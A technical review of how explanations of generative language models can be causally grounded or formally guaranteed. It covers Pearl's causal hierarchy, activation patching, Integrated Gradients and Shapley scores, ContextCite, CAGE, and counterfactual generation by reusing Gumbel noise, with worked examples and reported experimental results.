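# Causal grounding and formal guarantees for explanations of generative language models

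## What it means for an explanation to be causal or guaranteed

A generative language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its users and the researchers who study it often want to know why it produced a particular output. Some explanation methods score the words of the prompt by their influence on the output. Others prompt the model to explain its output, trace the internal components that produced it, or match the network to a simple algorithm that a person can read.

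Producing an explanation is easier than telling whether it is right. An explanation has causal grounding if it identifies something that caused the model's output. It has a formal guarantee if someone has proved a statement about it, for stated inputs and with a stated error. An explanation can have either property without the other.

### How a language model writes

The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) represents a model as a function $f_\theta$ that maps any sequence of tokens to a probability for every possible next token. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To write an answer, a program runs the network on the prompt, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence. It repeats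 the process with the longer sequence until it draws a special stop token. This is called autoregressive generation.

Write $f_\theta(y_t \mid \dots)$ for the probability that the network assigns to token $y_t$ after the sequence on the right of the bar. The probability of a whole output $y_1,\dots,y_T$ after a prompt $x$ is then a product with one factor per step:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} f_\theta(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

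Every factor after the first depends on the generated prefix, the tokens that the model has already written. A word in the prompt can therefore affect the tenth token directly or by changing the second, so explaining a single token does not explain the whole answer.

A further problem with the random draw is that a different seed can change the sampled token, and with it the entire explanation, as Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) describe in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*. Suppose a network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1. About one run in ten prints "Sydney", though the network's computation at that step is the same in every run. Anyone who asks why the model wrote "Sydney" has to decide whether they are asking about the token or about the probabilities it was drawn from.

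### Why knowing every weight is not enough

Someone who holds a network's weights can see everything inside it but does not understand what the weights do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that a neural network is a complete causal graph of itself, because it contains every step by which an input becomes an output. In medicine or economics, by contrast, investigators usually see data and have to guess at the mechanism. Having the full mechanism settles all causal questions in principle, since anyone who has it can simulate any change. In practice, though, the full causal account of one output is a list of billions of multiplications and additions, which no person can use.

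An explanation therefore leaves out nearly everything, and the omissions can make it wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an explanation inevitably loses information because it approximates the model's reasoning, and that the two will diverge on some inputs. They recommend asking how accurate an explanation is for a particular model, task or region of inputs, instead of searching for one that is accurate everywhere. This standard still requires specifying what the explanation should be accurate about.

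### Three levels of causal question

The structural causal model is the standard tool for stating causal claims exactly. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having background variables set by outside factors, a probability distribution over those variables, a set of variables inside the model, and a function for each inside variable that computes it from its direct causes. An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged.

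Their dice example shows why the notation is needed. Let $X$ be the sum of two dice and $Y$ the difference. An observer who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show one, so $P(Y=0 \mid X=2)=1$. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the dice do not change, so $P(Y=0 \mid do(X=2))=1/6$, the same as without the report. A sum of 2 therefore predicts the difference perfectly without affecting it.

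Observational data can sometimes suggest the opposite of a treatment's actual effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which patients with a natural resistance to a disease tend to show a symptom that prompts doctors to prescribe a drug. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the rest. Yet 25% would survive if doctors treated everyone, and 40% would survive if they treated no one. In this model, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. No experiment could produce that figure, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug.

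Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, calls the three levels these questions belong to association, intervention and counterfactual. He associates them with seeing, doing and imagining in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018).

In a language model the inside variables are the tokens and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. The layers supply the functions, and the prompt and the random draws come from outside. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, work through the levels with the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

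| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusals? | An observer can predict refusals from this layer |
| Intervention | Does setting those activations to other values change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusals on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, which tricked the model into complying, what change of activation would have produced a refusal? | That change would have worked in that run |

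Evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next level up. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version of this rule, showing that for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Inference from higher levels to lower ones does work, since a model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer the simpler ones.

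Claims in language model research may fairly often be stronger than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals and found that roughly half could be read that way. The count depends on how they mapped verbs to levels of claim. A word like "encodes" can count as a counterfactual claim even where the writer meant something looser, so the figure reflects wording more than false findings.

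Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable, while Mueller writes that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because the investigator controls the whole computation. Both seem right about different variables. For raw activations, an investigator can observe the counterfactual outcome by running the same prompt again with one activation changed and everything else the same, although holding the random draws fixed over a whole text is harder than it sounds. Counterfactual claims are harder to verify when the variable is a human concept, such as whether the model recognised a request as harmful, because someone must first show which activations represent that concept.

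### When removing a cause changes nothing

Most causal work on network internals uses interventions. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. Both suggest an intuitive test, in which researchers conclude that a component did not matter if removing it leaves the output unchanged.

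Testing causes by removing them one at a time fails when several are present and each is sufficient alone for the same effect, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a lamp $C$ is on whenever switch $A$ or switch $B$ is on, and both are on. Turning off only $A$ leaves the lamp lit because of $B$, and turning off only $B$ leaves it lit because of $A$. Someone using this test will wrongly conclude that neither switch has anything to do with the lamp.

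Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the same structure, in which either $A$ or $B$ is enough for $C$, to show that the direction of a patch matters. Corrupting $A$ or $B$ alone in a run where the model behaves correctly has no effect, but restoring either one in a run where both are corrupted brings back the correct behaviour. If $C$ instead needs both $A$ and $B$, corrupting either breaks the behaviour, and restoring either alone has no effect. Testing in both directions catches both simple cases. It does not solve the general problem, because larger groups of components can be redundant in more complicated ways and the number of groups grows exponentially, reaching about $10^{30}$ for a hundred components.

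In 2024, Mueller was cautious about how common this is in real models. Researchers had found backup components that take over when another fails, but nobody had shown a large language model in which several components are active at once and each is enough on its own. He added that effects in networks usually add up, so each contributing component has some measurable effect.

Later evidence suggests that redundancy is common, at least in small models. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports the effects of removing attention heads, which move information between token positions, from models that had learned to copy text. In small models or early in training, removing one or two heads destroyed this ability. By the end of training, no single head was critical in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and destroying the ability required removing a group of three. *Explicit Fuzzy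 Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a network built from readable logical units. Switching off one unit changed next-token predictions by a negligible amount, less than a thousandth of a nat. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same feature, and recommends removing the feature from all of them at once.

These experiments do not establish whether the spare copies were active all along or became active only after the damage, so they do not fully resolve Mueller's doubt. The distinction matters little to someone who has just removed a component and seen no change, because in either case the unchanged output is weak evidence that the component was idle.

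### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A second system trained on human-written explanations can produce a fluent rationale for each of the model's decisions, and these rationales will be plausible whether or not they have any connection to the decisions.

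They infer that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could recognise the true explanation would not need one. Nor does better performance by users prove that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the output.

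Real tools also carry this danger. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews studies in which people often found a model's explanation of itself persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Faithfulness is also difficult to measure directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions vary across tasks and models. Part of the trouble is that a claim of faithfulness alone has no estimand, meaning no exact quantity that the explanation is supposed to measure. "This token mattered" could be a claim at any of the three levels: about prediction, about the average effect of deleting the token, or about this one output.

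### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Papers on explanation use the word "guarantee" for at least four different things, and only some of them concern whether the explanation is correct.

An axiom is a property that a method's scores always satisfy. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which scores input feature $i$ by following a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulating the slope of the output $F$ along the way:

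$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores satisfy an axiom named completeness: they sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, so they account for the whole difference between input and baseline.

A deductive guarantee is a proof that a statement holds for every input in a stated set, or a proved bound on an average over that set. *FAME* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for explanations that are subsets of the input features. Each subset is proved sufficient, meaning that the property of interest stays the same when those features keep their actual values and the others vary within a stated region. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared proved explanations with those of two popular faster methods that also look for sufficient features, and at most 25% of the faster methods' answers were sufficient.

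A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the network's response on 950 of 1,000 prompts drawn independently from some source. Hoeffding's inequality then shows, with 95% confidence, that the explanation's accuracy on prompts from that source is at least about 91%. The bound applies only to prompts from that source.

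The remaining kind of guarantee bounds the computation needed to find an explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that computing explanations with proofs is often intractable for neural networks, which is why much of the work concerns simpler models such as decision trees. A theorem that an algorithm finishes in reasonable time is therefore valuable, but it does not show that the explanation is right, since an algorithm that always returns the first word of the prompt would also finish quickly.

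Activation patching can give a causal explanation without any of these guarantees. Heimersheim and Nanda describe running a model on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its value from a run on "The Louvre is in". If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the swap caused the shift, because nothing else differed between the patched and unpatched runs. But the result covers only the prompts tested, so it doesn't establish whether the same activation plays this role for bridges or in French.

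Integrated Gradients illustrates the opposite case. The single-input functions $x$, $2x-x^2$ and $3x-2x^2$ all rise from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 1 at an actual input of 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But their slopes at the actual input are 1, 0 and −1. A small increase in the input therefore raises the first function, leaves the second almost unchanged and lowers the third, and the score does not distinguish these cases.

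Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem applies generally to methods that satisfy completeness and a second axiom, linearity, including Integrated Gradients and the widely used SHAP. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a person who uses these methods' scores to predict how the output changes when a feature changes may do no better than random guessing. This result describes the worst case over all models in the class, and the methods do work for linear models, but they also failed on average in tests on eight standard datasets of tables and images. As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding what one wants to know, then changing the feature and querying the model many times.

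A reader can also draw the wrong causal conclusion from a deductive proof. When both switches are on, the set $\{A\}$ is a provably sufficient explanation of the lamp being lit, because the lamp stays lit with $A$ on whether $B$ is on or off. No smaller set is sufficient. The same is true of $\{B\}$. If a program returns only $\{A\}$, its proof is correct, but a reader who takes $A$ to be the only cause misses $B$.

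## Scores that credit tokens in the prompt

Feature attribution methods give each part of a model's input a number that represents its contribution to the output. For a language model, the parts are usually tokens, words or sentences, and a reader typically sees the prompt with higher-scoring parts shaded darker. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which take one input and return one label. Some methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, while others remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

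### Scores from slopes

The simplest slope-based score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input number increases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows with a one-variable network how the gradient can mislead. The function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes from the baseline to the actual input, so its score includes the rise.

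Tokens are not numbers, so on text the method works with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. A common baseline sets every embedding to zero. A program moves all the embeddings from the baseline $e'$ to their actual values $e$ in $n$ equal steps and computes a gradient at each step. The score of token $i$ is

$$A_i \approx \sum_{k}(e_{ik}-e'_{ik})\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F\big(e'+\tfrac{s}{n}(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

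where $k$ runs over the numbers in one embedding. $F$ is a single output number, such as the logit of the token that the model wrote (the raw score that the network converts into a probability). Almost none of the points along the way is the embedding of a real token, so the scores depend partly on how the network behaves on inputs it never receives in use.

The case for Integrated Gradients rests on axioms. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness, which requires the scores to sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, gives meaning to their size and sign. Three other axioms require that a variable the function ignores scores zero, that two networks computing the same function get the same scores, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores (linearity). Only methods that accumulate slopes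 along a path satisfy all four. Of these, only Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight path, treats interchangeable variables alike.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such uniqueness result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so it doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients is the right method. If the class also includes averages over several paths, the Shapley value, a method from game theory that economists have also used for sharing costs, satisfies the same axioms.

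### Scores from deletions

The most direct way to score a sentence, called leave-one-out, is to delete it and record how much the output changes. The Shapley value instead adds features to the baseline one at a time and gives each feature the average change it causes when added, taken over all possible orders. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate this average. With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, so applying the idea to long prompts requires shortcuts.

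Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present a framework called MExGen. It first scores whole sentences, then splits only selected ones into phrases or words and scores those. Every round needs a number that measures the output. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original output $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ under an altered prompt $x$:

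$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log f_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If only the model's text output is available, MExGen has the model answer the altered prompt and measures how similar the new answer is to the old one. This is a different estimand from the log probability, which measures how likely the old answer remains, because the similarity score depends on the new answer the model writes.

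One of MExGen's scoring algorithms, L-SHAP, keeps the number of model queries proportional to the length of the prompt by looking only at nearby text. To score unit $s$, it removes small sets $A$ of neighbouring units and measures the further effect of removing $s$ as well:

$$\xi_s=\sum_{A}\frac{S(x^{(A)})-S(x^{(A\cup\{s\})})}{Z_{|A|}}$$

Here $x^{(A)}$ is the prompt without the units in $A$, and $Z_{|A|}$ is the number of sets of that size. If the first and last paragraphs of a long article state the same fact, L-SHAP never removes both statements together because of this shortcut, so each could score close to zero even if the answer depends on the fact. MExGen's other main algorithm, C-LIME, fits a linear formula to the effects of altering a few units at a time.

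Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested both algorithms by altering the highest-scoring tokens, up to a fifth of the text, and measuring how far the output score fell. On news summaries by a small model, DistilBART, both algorithms reached 14.7 on this measure, against 10.7 for the SHAP library's default method for text. The gap was much smaller on question answering, with 61.2 for C-LIME and 59.4 for SHAP. The researchers also asked 88 machine learning practitioners which explanations seemed more faithful. Significantly more chose scores based on text similarity than scores based on the model's own probabilities, although the probability-based scores had done better in the automated tests. The researchers acknowledge that the survey measured perception, not fidelity.

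ContextCite is a more statistical approach. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the prompt supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it. To find such causes, ContextCite works as follows:

1. It takes a statement from the model's answer and splits the supplied documents into sentences.
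2. It deletes a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with probability one half.
3. It computes the probability $p$ that the model would still write the original statement, and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value.
4. After a number of such deletions, it fits a linear formula that predicts this value from which sentences were present. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes small coefficients to zero.

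The coefficients are the scores. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to estimate the scores for a context of 98 sentences, because only two of the sentences mattered much. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores against the effects of new random deletions. ContextCite predicted these effects better than gradients, text similarity or the model's attention weights. Attention weights were almost as good for one model but poor for another. When the documents contained a planted instruction meant to hijack the answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

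This is causal evidence at the level of intervention, since the program deletes the sentences and measures the result. The estimand is also fairly clear. It is roughly the average effect of a sentence on the log-odds of one fixed statement, over random deletions of the other sentences. Running these deletions again for every new answer takes a lot of computation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce the computation by learning how much weight to give each attention head so that attention predicts the effects of deletion. The resulting scores predict the effects of deletions that nobody has run for the new answer.

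### What completeness leaves open

Suppose an output depends on two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each with a baseline of 0. The table gives each method's scores for $a$ and $b$ in three small cases. In the first, either input alone is enough to produce the output, like the two switches that each light a lamp. In the second, the output needs both inputs.

| Output | Actual values of $a$, $b$ | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
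|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b-ab$ (either is enough) | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| $ab$ (both are needed) | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| $\min(a,b)$ | 1, 3 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are complete, so their scores sum to 1 in every row. Yet they give the same scores in the first two cases, even though deleting one input leaves the output at 1 in one case and lowers it to 0 in the other. An ordinary linear fit over all four input combinations, an idealised version of ContextCite, also gives ½ to each input in both cases. The fits differ only in their constant term, which is not one of the scores. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, but it gives no credit to either of two redundant causes.

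The $\min$ example comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which describes the choice between the two complete methods in this example as somewhat subjective. The choice is less subjective once someone specifies the intervention. Setting $b$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so a score of zero for $b$ is misleading about that intervention. The same score is correct for lowering $b$ from 3 to 2, which would leave the output unchanged. Completeness requires only that the scores sum to the effect of changing all the inputs at once, so a single score need not match the effect of changing that input alone.

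This weakness lies behind the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. The theorem concerns a user who applies some rule to the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about how the output responds when a feature changes, such as whether it rises or falls. Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem assumes that the question is about the model's behaviour in a limited region around the input, and that the class of models is rich enough that behaviour in that region doesn't determine behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the last condition. Under these assumptions, the rule's rate of correct "yes" answers plus its rate of correct "no" answers is at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than flipping a coin.

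An additive model, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, shows why. With a single baseline $x'$, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give feature $j$ the score $f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j)$, which depends on $f_j$ at only two points. Two models can therefore have identical scores even if $f_j$ rises near $x_j$ in one and falls there in the other, as with the curves $x$ and $3x-2x^2$ earlier. A rule that answers "rises" with probability $q$ from these scores is right with probability $q$ for the rising model and $1-q$ for the falling one, so its probabilities of being right on the two models always sum to 1.

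The theorem does not cover leave-one-out, which is not complete, or the plain gradient, which is by definition correct about very small changes. In the flat-topped example above, zero correctly described the effect of moving $x$ slightly from 2, but not the effect of setting it to 0. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a separate, machine-checked proof that rankings of strongly correlated features cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once.) The theorem also assumes that the user has a definite question, which takes more work to settle on for generated text than for a classifier.

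### Five choices that fix the question

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the same method, Integrated Gradients, gives different attribution maps depending on which tokens can receive credit and which part of the output is being explained. In its example, a model is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". The first two set-ups explain only the word "noir". If every earlier token can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words strongly constrain what comes next. If only the prompt can receive credit, it concentrates on "black". A third set-up explains the whole French sentence at once and again credits only the prompt.

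The difficulty is that the words "Le chien est" are outputs of the model and also inputs to its next step. Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores should state five choices, which he calls an attribution contract:

| Choice | What it settles | One possible contract for "noir" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number that the method divides up | Log probability of "noir" |
| Conditioning | What stays at its actual value throughout | "Le chien est" |
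| Output | The token or passage to explain | "noir" |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token at a time, left to right |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The prompt |

Nguyen uses "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading credit on the model's own words as evidence that the prompt did not matter. The scores only measure which tokens helped predict the next one, so they can't rule out that the prompt influenced the model's earlier words. A developer might investigate an invented fact in a summary by scoring all the preceding tokens, find most of the credit on the half-written summary, and conclude that the source document played no part. If a misleading sentence in the document had in fact influenced the earlier part of the summary, the developer would then try to fix the model's decoding when the problem was in the document.

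Nguyen measured how much the choices matter in OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available language model, on 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and he applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each token. When all earlier tokens could receive credit, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total (ignoring signs), slightly more than the question's 25%. The system prompt received 10%, and the remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the marker at the start of the text, which absorbs attention without carrying content.

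Holding the prefix fixed moved its 29% share elsewhere and also reordered the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order, and only about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens stayed in the top five. Explaining a token's log probability instead of its logit changed the order by a similar amount (0.57). The orderings for log probability and plain probability had a correlation of only 0.47, even though a token's log probability rises exactly when its probability does. These figures come from short factual answers by one model, and the 29% share in particular could be quite different for long texts.

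### When completeness itself fails

The same experiment revealed a problem with completeness, whose proof assumes a continuous function. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, the layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As Integrated Gradients moves the embeddings from zero to their actual values, the router's picks change and the output jumps. Accumulating gradients misses these jumps. For example, a function that equals 0 below $x=0.5$ and 1 above it has zero slope on both sides, so accumulating its slopes from 0 to 1 gives 0, where completeness requires 1.

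Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change, on 60 of the questions. When the router could select different experts at each step, the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. When he kept the experts selected for the real input fixed throughout, the error fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. His code recovered the correct scores almost exactly on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely cause. Two other mixture-of-experts models showed the same general pattern.

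Freezing the router brings the scores closer to completeness partly by changing the function they describe. The frozen scores describe a network with fixed routes, whereas the actual model would recompute its routes if the prompt changed. The two networks match at this input but may differ at others.

Nguyen tested the incomplete scores by removing the highest-scoring tokens in order and comparing the effect with removing tokens in random order. The attribution order did better for 91% of the tokens he was explaining. In the reverse test, which restores tokens in order of score, it did better for 78%. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to success (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22), so completeness is a poor indicator of whether a ranking is useful. However, random order is a weak baseline that most sensible rankings would probably beat.

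Nguyen also correctly notes that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to Integrated Gradients on this model, because the method is incomplete there. This offers little reassurance, since falling outside the theorem does not prove that the method works, and completeness was the reason to use it.

### Passing credit through the written tokens

Holding the prefix fixed isolates the prompt's direct effect on a token and excludes any effect that passes through earlier generated words. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, this indirect effect may account for most of the prompt's influence on the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover it with a method called CAGE.

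CAGE starts from any existing method that scores the earlier tokens for each generated token. It replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that the scores behind each generated token sum to 1. It then passes credit backwards. Suppose a prompt mentions that Marie lives in Lyon and asks which currency she uses, and the model writes that Lyon is in France, so she uses the euro. Say that "France" takes 0.9 of its credit from "Lyon" in the prompt and 0.1 from the rest of the prompt, while "euro" takes 0.7 from "France", 0.1 directly from "Lyon" and 0.2 from the rest. Direct scores would then rank "Lyon" below the rest of the prompt. CAGE gives it $0.1+0.7\times0.9=0.73$, and the rest gets 0.27. With the rescaled scores in a matrix $A$, one formula does this for all tokens at once:

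$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots$$

The term $A^2$ collects influence that passes through one intermediate token, $A^3$ through two, and so on. The series ends because tokens can influence only later tokens.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and tracked the probability of the original output. Deleting in CAGE's order lowered the probability faster in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on the third, a set of arithmetic problems. On the arithmetic problems, they also counted how many of the sentences needed for a correct solution received a fair share of credit, and CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The deletion results are stronger evidence because the sentence count is valid only if the model used every needed sentence. If the model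 had skipped one, the count would give a low score to a faithful explanation.

CAGE is right to pass credit through intermediate tokens, since the prompt can affect a late token through earlier ones. However, the amounts of credit it passes are harder to defend as causal effects.

Setting negative scores to zero hides any part of the prompt that made the output less likely, even though such a part is also a cause. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores, signs flipped and values exploded as the scores multiplied along the graph, and deletion results generally got worse. These are good practical reasons for removing negative scores, but they do not show that the inhibiting effects were unimportant.

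Rescaling also removes information about how large the raw scores were. Raw scores of 0.002 and 0.001 become two thirds and one third, as 0.8 and 0.4 would. If a model answers from what it learned in training and barely uses the prompt, CAGE still gives the prompt scores that add up to one, whereas ContextCite can give every sentence a score near zero.

Multiplying shares along a path assumes that if one token affects a second, and the second affects a third, then the first affects the third. This is often false. In the example, replacing "Lyon" with "Berlin" would presumably change "France" to "Germany", but Marie would still use the euro, even though the path through "France" carries most of the credit for "Lyon". Replacing "Lyon" with "London" would change the answer. A share of 0.73 cannot distinguish between these replacements because it does not specify what "Lyon" is compared with.

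Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a description of the model's internal computation, and that seems the right way to use it. Their deletion test re-scores the original text, so it cannot show which intermediate words the model would have written after the deletion. Measuring the effect that passes through "France" would require changing the prompt and letting the model write the intermediate words again.

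## What the model would have written under a different prompt

When a model writes again from a changed prompt, the new text can differ from the old one both because the prompt is different and because the random draws that picked each token are different. According to *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations, two prompts that differ in a single concept often lead a model to write entirely different stories. The benchmark therefore uses deterministic decoding, which always gives the same text for the same prompt.

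If a model generates text without random draws, the counterfactual is whatever it writes on the new prompt. When generation does involve random draws, a user can still ask what the model would have written in a particular run under a different prompt, given the text it actually wrote. This question belongs to the counterfactual level, the highest of Pearl's three. Researchers disagree about whether the answer should depend on the draws made in the original run.

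### Why the probabilities leave the answer open

Suppose a model can write only token A or token B. On the original prompt it gives A a probability of 0.6, and it writes A. On the new prompt the probability of A is 0.5. Whether this same run would still have produced A depends on how the program turns probabilities into tokens. Here are three ways to do it:

- The program draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and writes A if $u$ is below the probability of A. Since A appeared, $u$ was below 0.6. It was also below 0.5 with probability $0.5/0.6=5/6$, so A survives with that probability.
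- The program does the same on the original prompt, but on the new one it writes A if $u$ is above 0.5. Now A survives only if $u$ was between 0.5 and 0.6, which has probability $0.1/0.6=1/6$.
- The program draws a separate number for each prompt, and A survives with probability 1/2.

The second program is contrived, but all three write A 60% of the time on one prompt and 50% of the time on the other, so nobody could tell them apart by running them on either prompt, however many times. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, point out that interventions do not settle counterfactuals for language models either. The counterfactual is not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence is compatible with more than one answer. In this example, the probabilities of A on the two prompts are compatible with any counterfactual probability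 from 1/6 to 5/6. If the two probabilities of A add up to 1 or less, the range can be as wide as 0 to 1.

### Reusing the noise

Ravfogel's group and another one independently proposed the same way to choose a mechanism. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel and colleagues both use the Gumbel-max construction. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the program draws a noise value $U_v$ from the Gumbel distribution, for which $P(U_v\le u)=\exp(-e^{-u})$. It adds the noise to the token's logit $\ell_v$ and writes the token with the largest total:

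$$t=\arg\max_v\,(\ell_v+U_v)$$

This gives each token exactly its usual probability. Write $Z=\sum_v e^{\ell_v}$. To find the probability that $v$ wins, one takes the density for its total being $s$ while all other totals are below $s$, and integrates over $s$:

$$P(v\text{ wins})=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\ell_v-s}\,\exp(-Ze^{-s})\,ds=\frac{e^{\ell_v}}{Z}$$

The noise is now the only source of randomness. To get a counterfactual, the program changes the prompt, recomputes the logits and reuses the noise.

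In the example, the model produces A on the original prompt if $U_A-U_B$ exceeds $\log(0.4/0.6)\approx-0.41$, which happens with probability 0.6. On the new prompt the threshold is 0, which the difference exceeds with probability 0.5. Given that the model produced A originally, it would produce A again with probability 0.5/0.6 = 5/6, as under the first program. If the probability of A had risen to 0.7 instead, the threshold would have fallen to about −0.85, and any noise that produced A before would produce it again.

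This is a case of counterfactual stability, a property under which the outcome can switch to another token only if that token's probability grew by a larger factor than the observed token's. When the observed token A rises from 0.6 to 0.7, B falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so the outcome cannot switch to B.

Chatzi and colleagues keep the noise by saving the state of the random number generator at every step, which takes little memory. This works only if someone planned for it. Ravfogel and colleagues can start from a finished text whose noise nobody recorded:

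1. They run the original model over the text to get the logits at each step.
2. For the token that appears in the text, they draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log Z$.
3. For every other token, they draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winner's total.
4. They subtract the logits from the totals, which leaves noise that would have produced the observed text.
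5. They change the model or the prompt and generate with this noise, drawing fresh noise once the new text is longer than the old one.

Many noise values are compatible with the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts.

Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for another sentence and a half, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Changing the name alone shifted the model's probabilities enough to turn a sad ending into a happy one. In a larger test, with 4,000 altered answers from each of two models, reusing the noise produced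 texts closer to the originals than fresh noise did.

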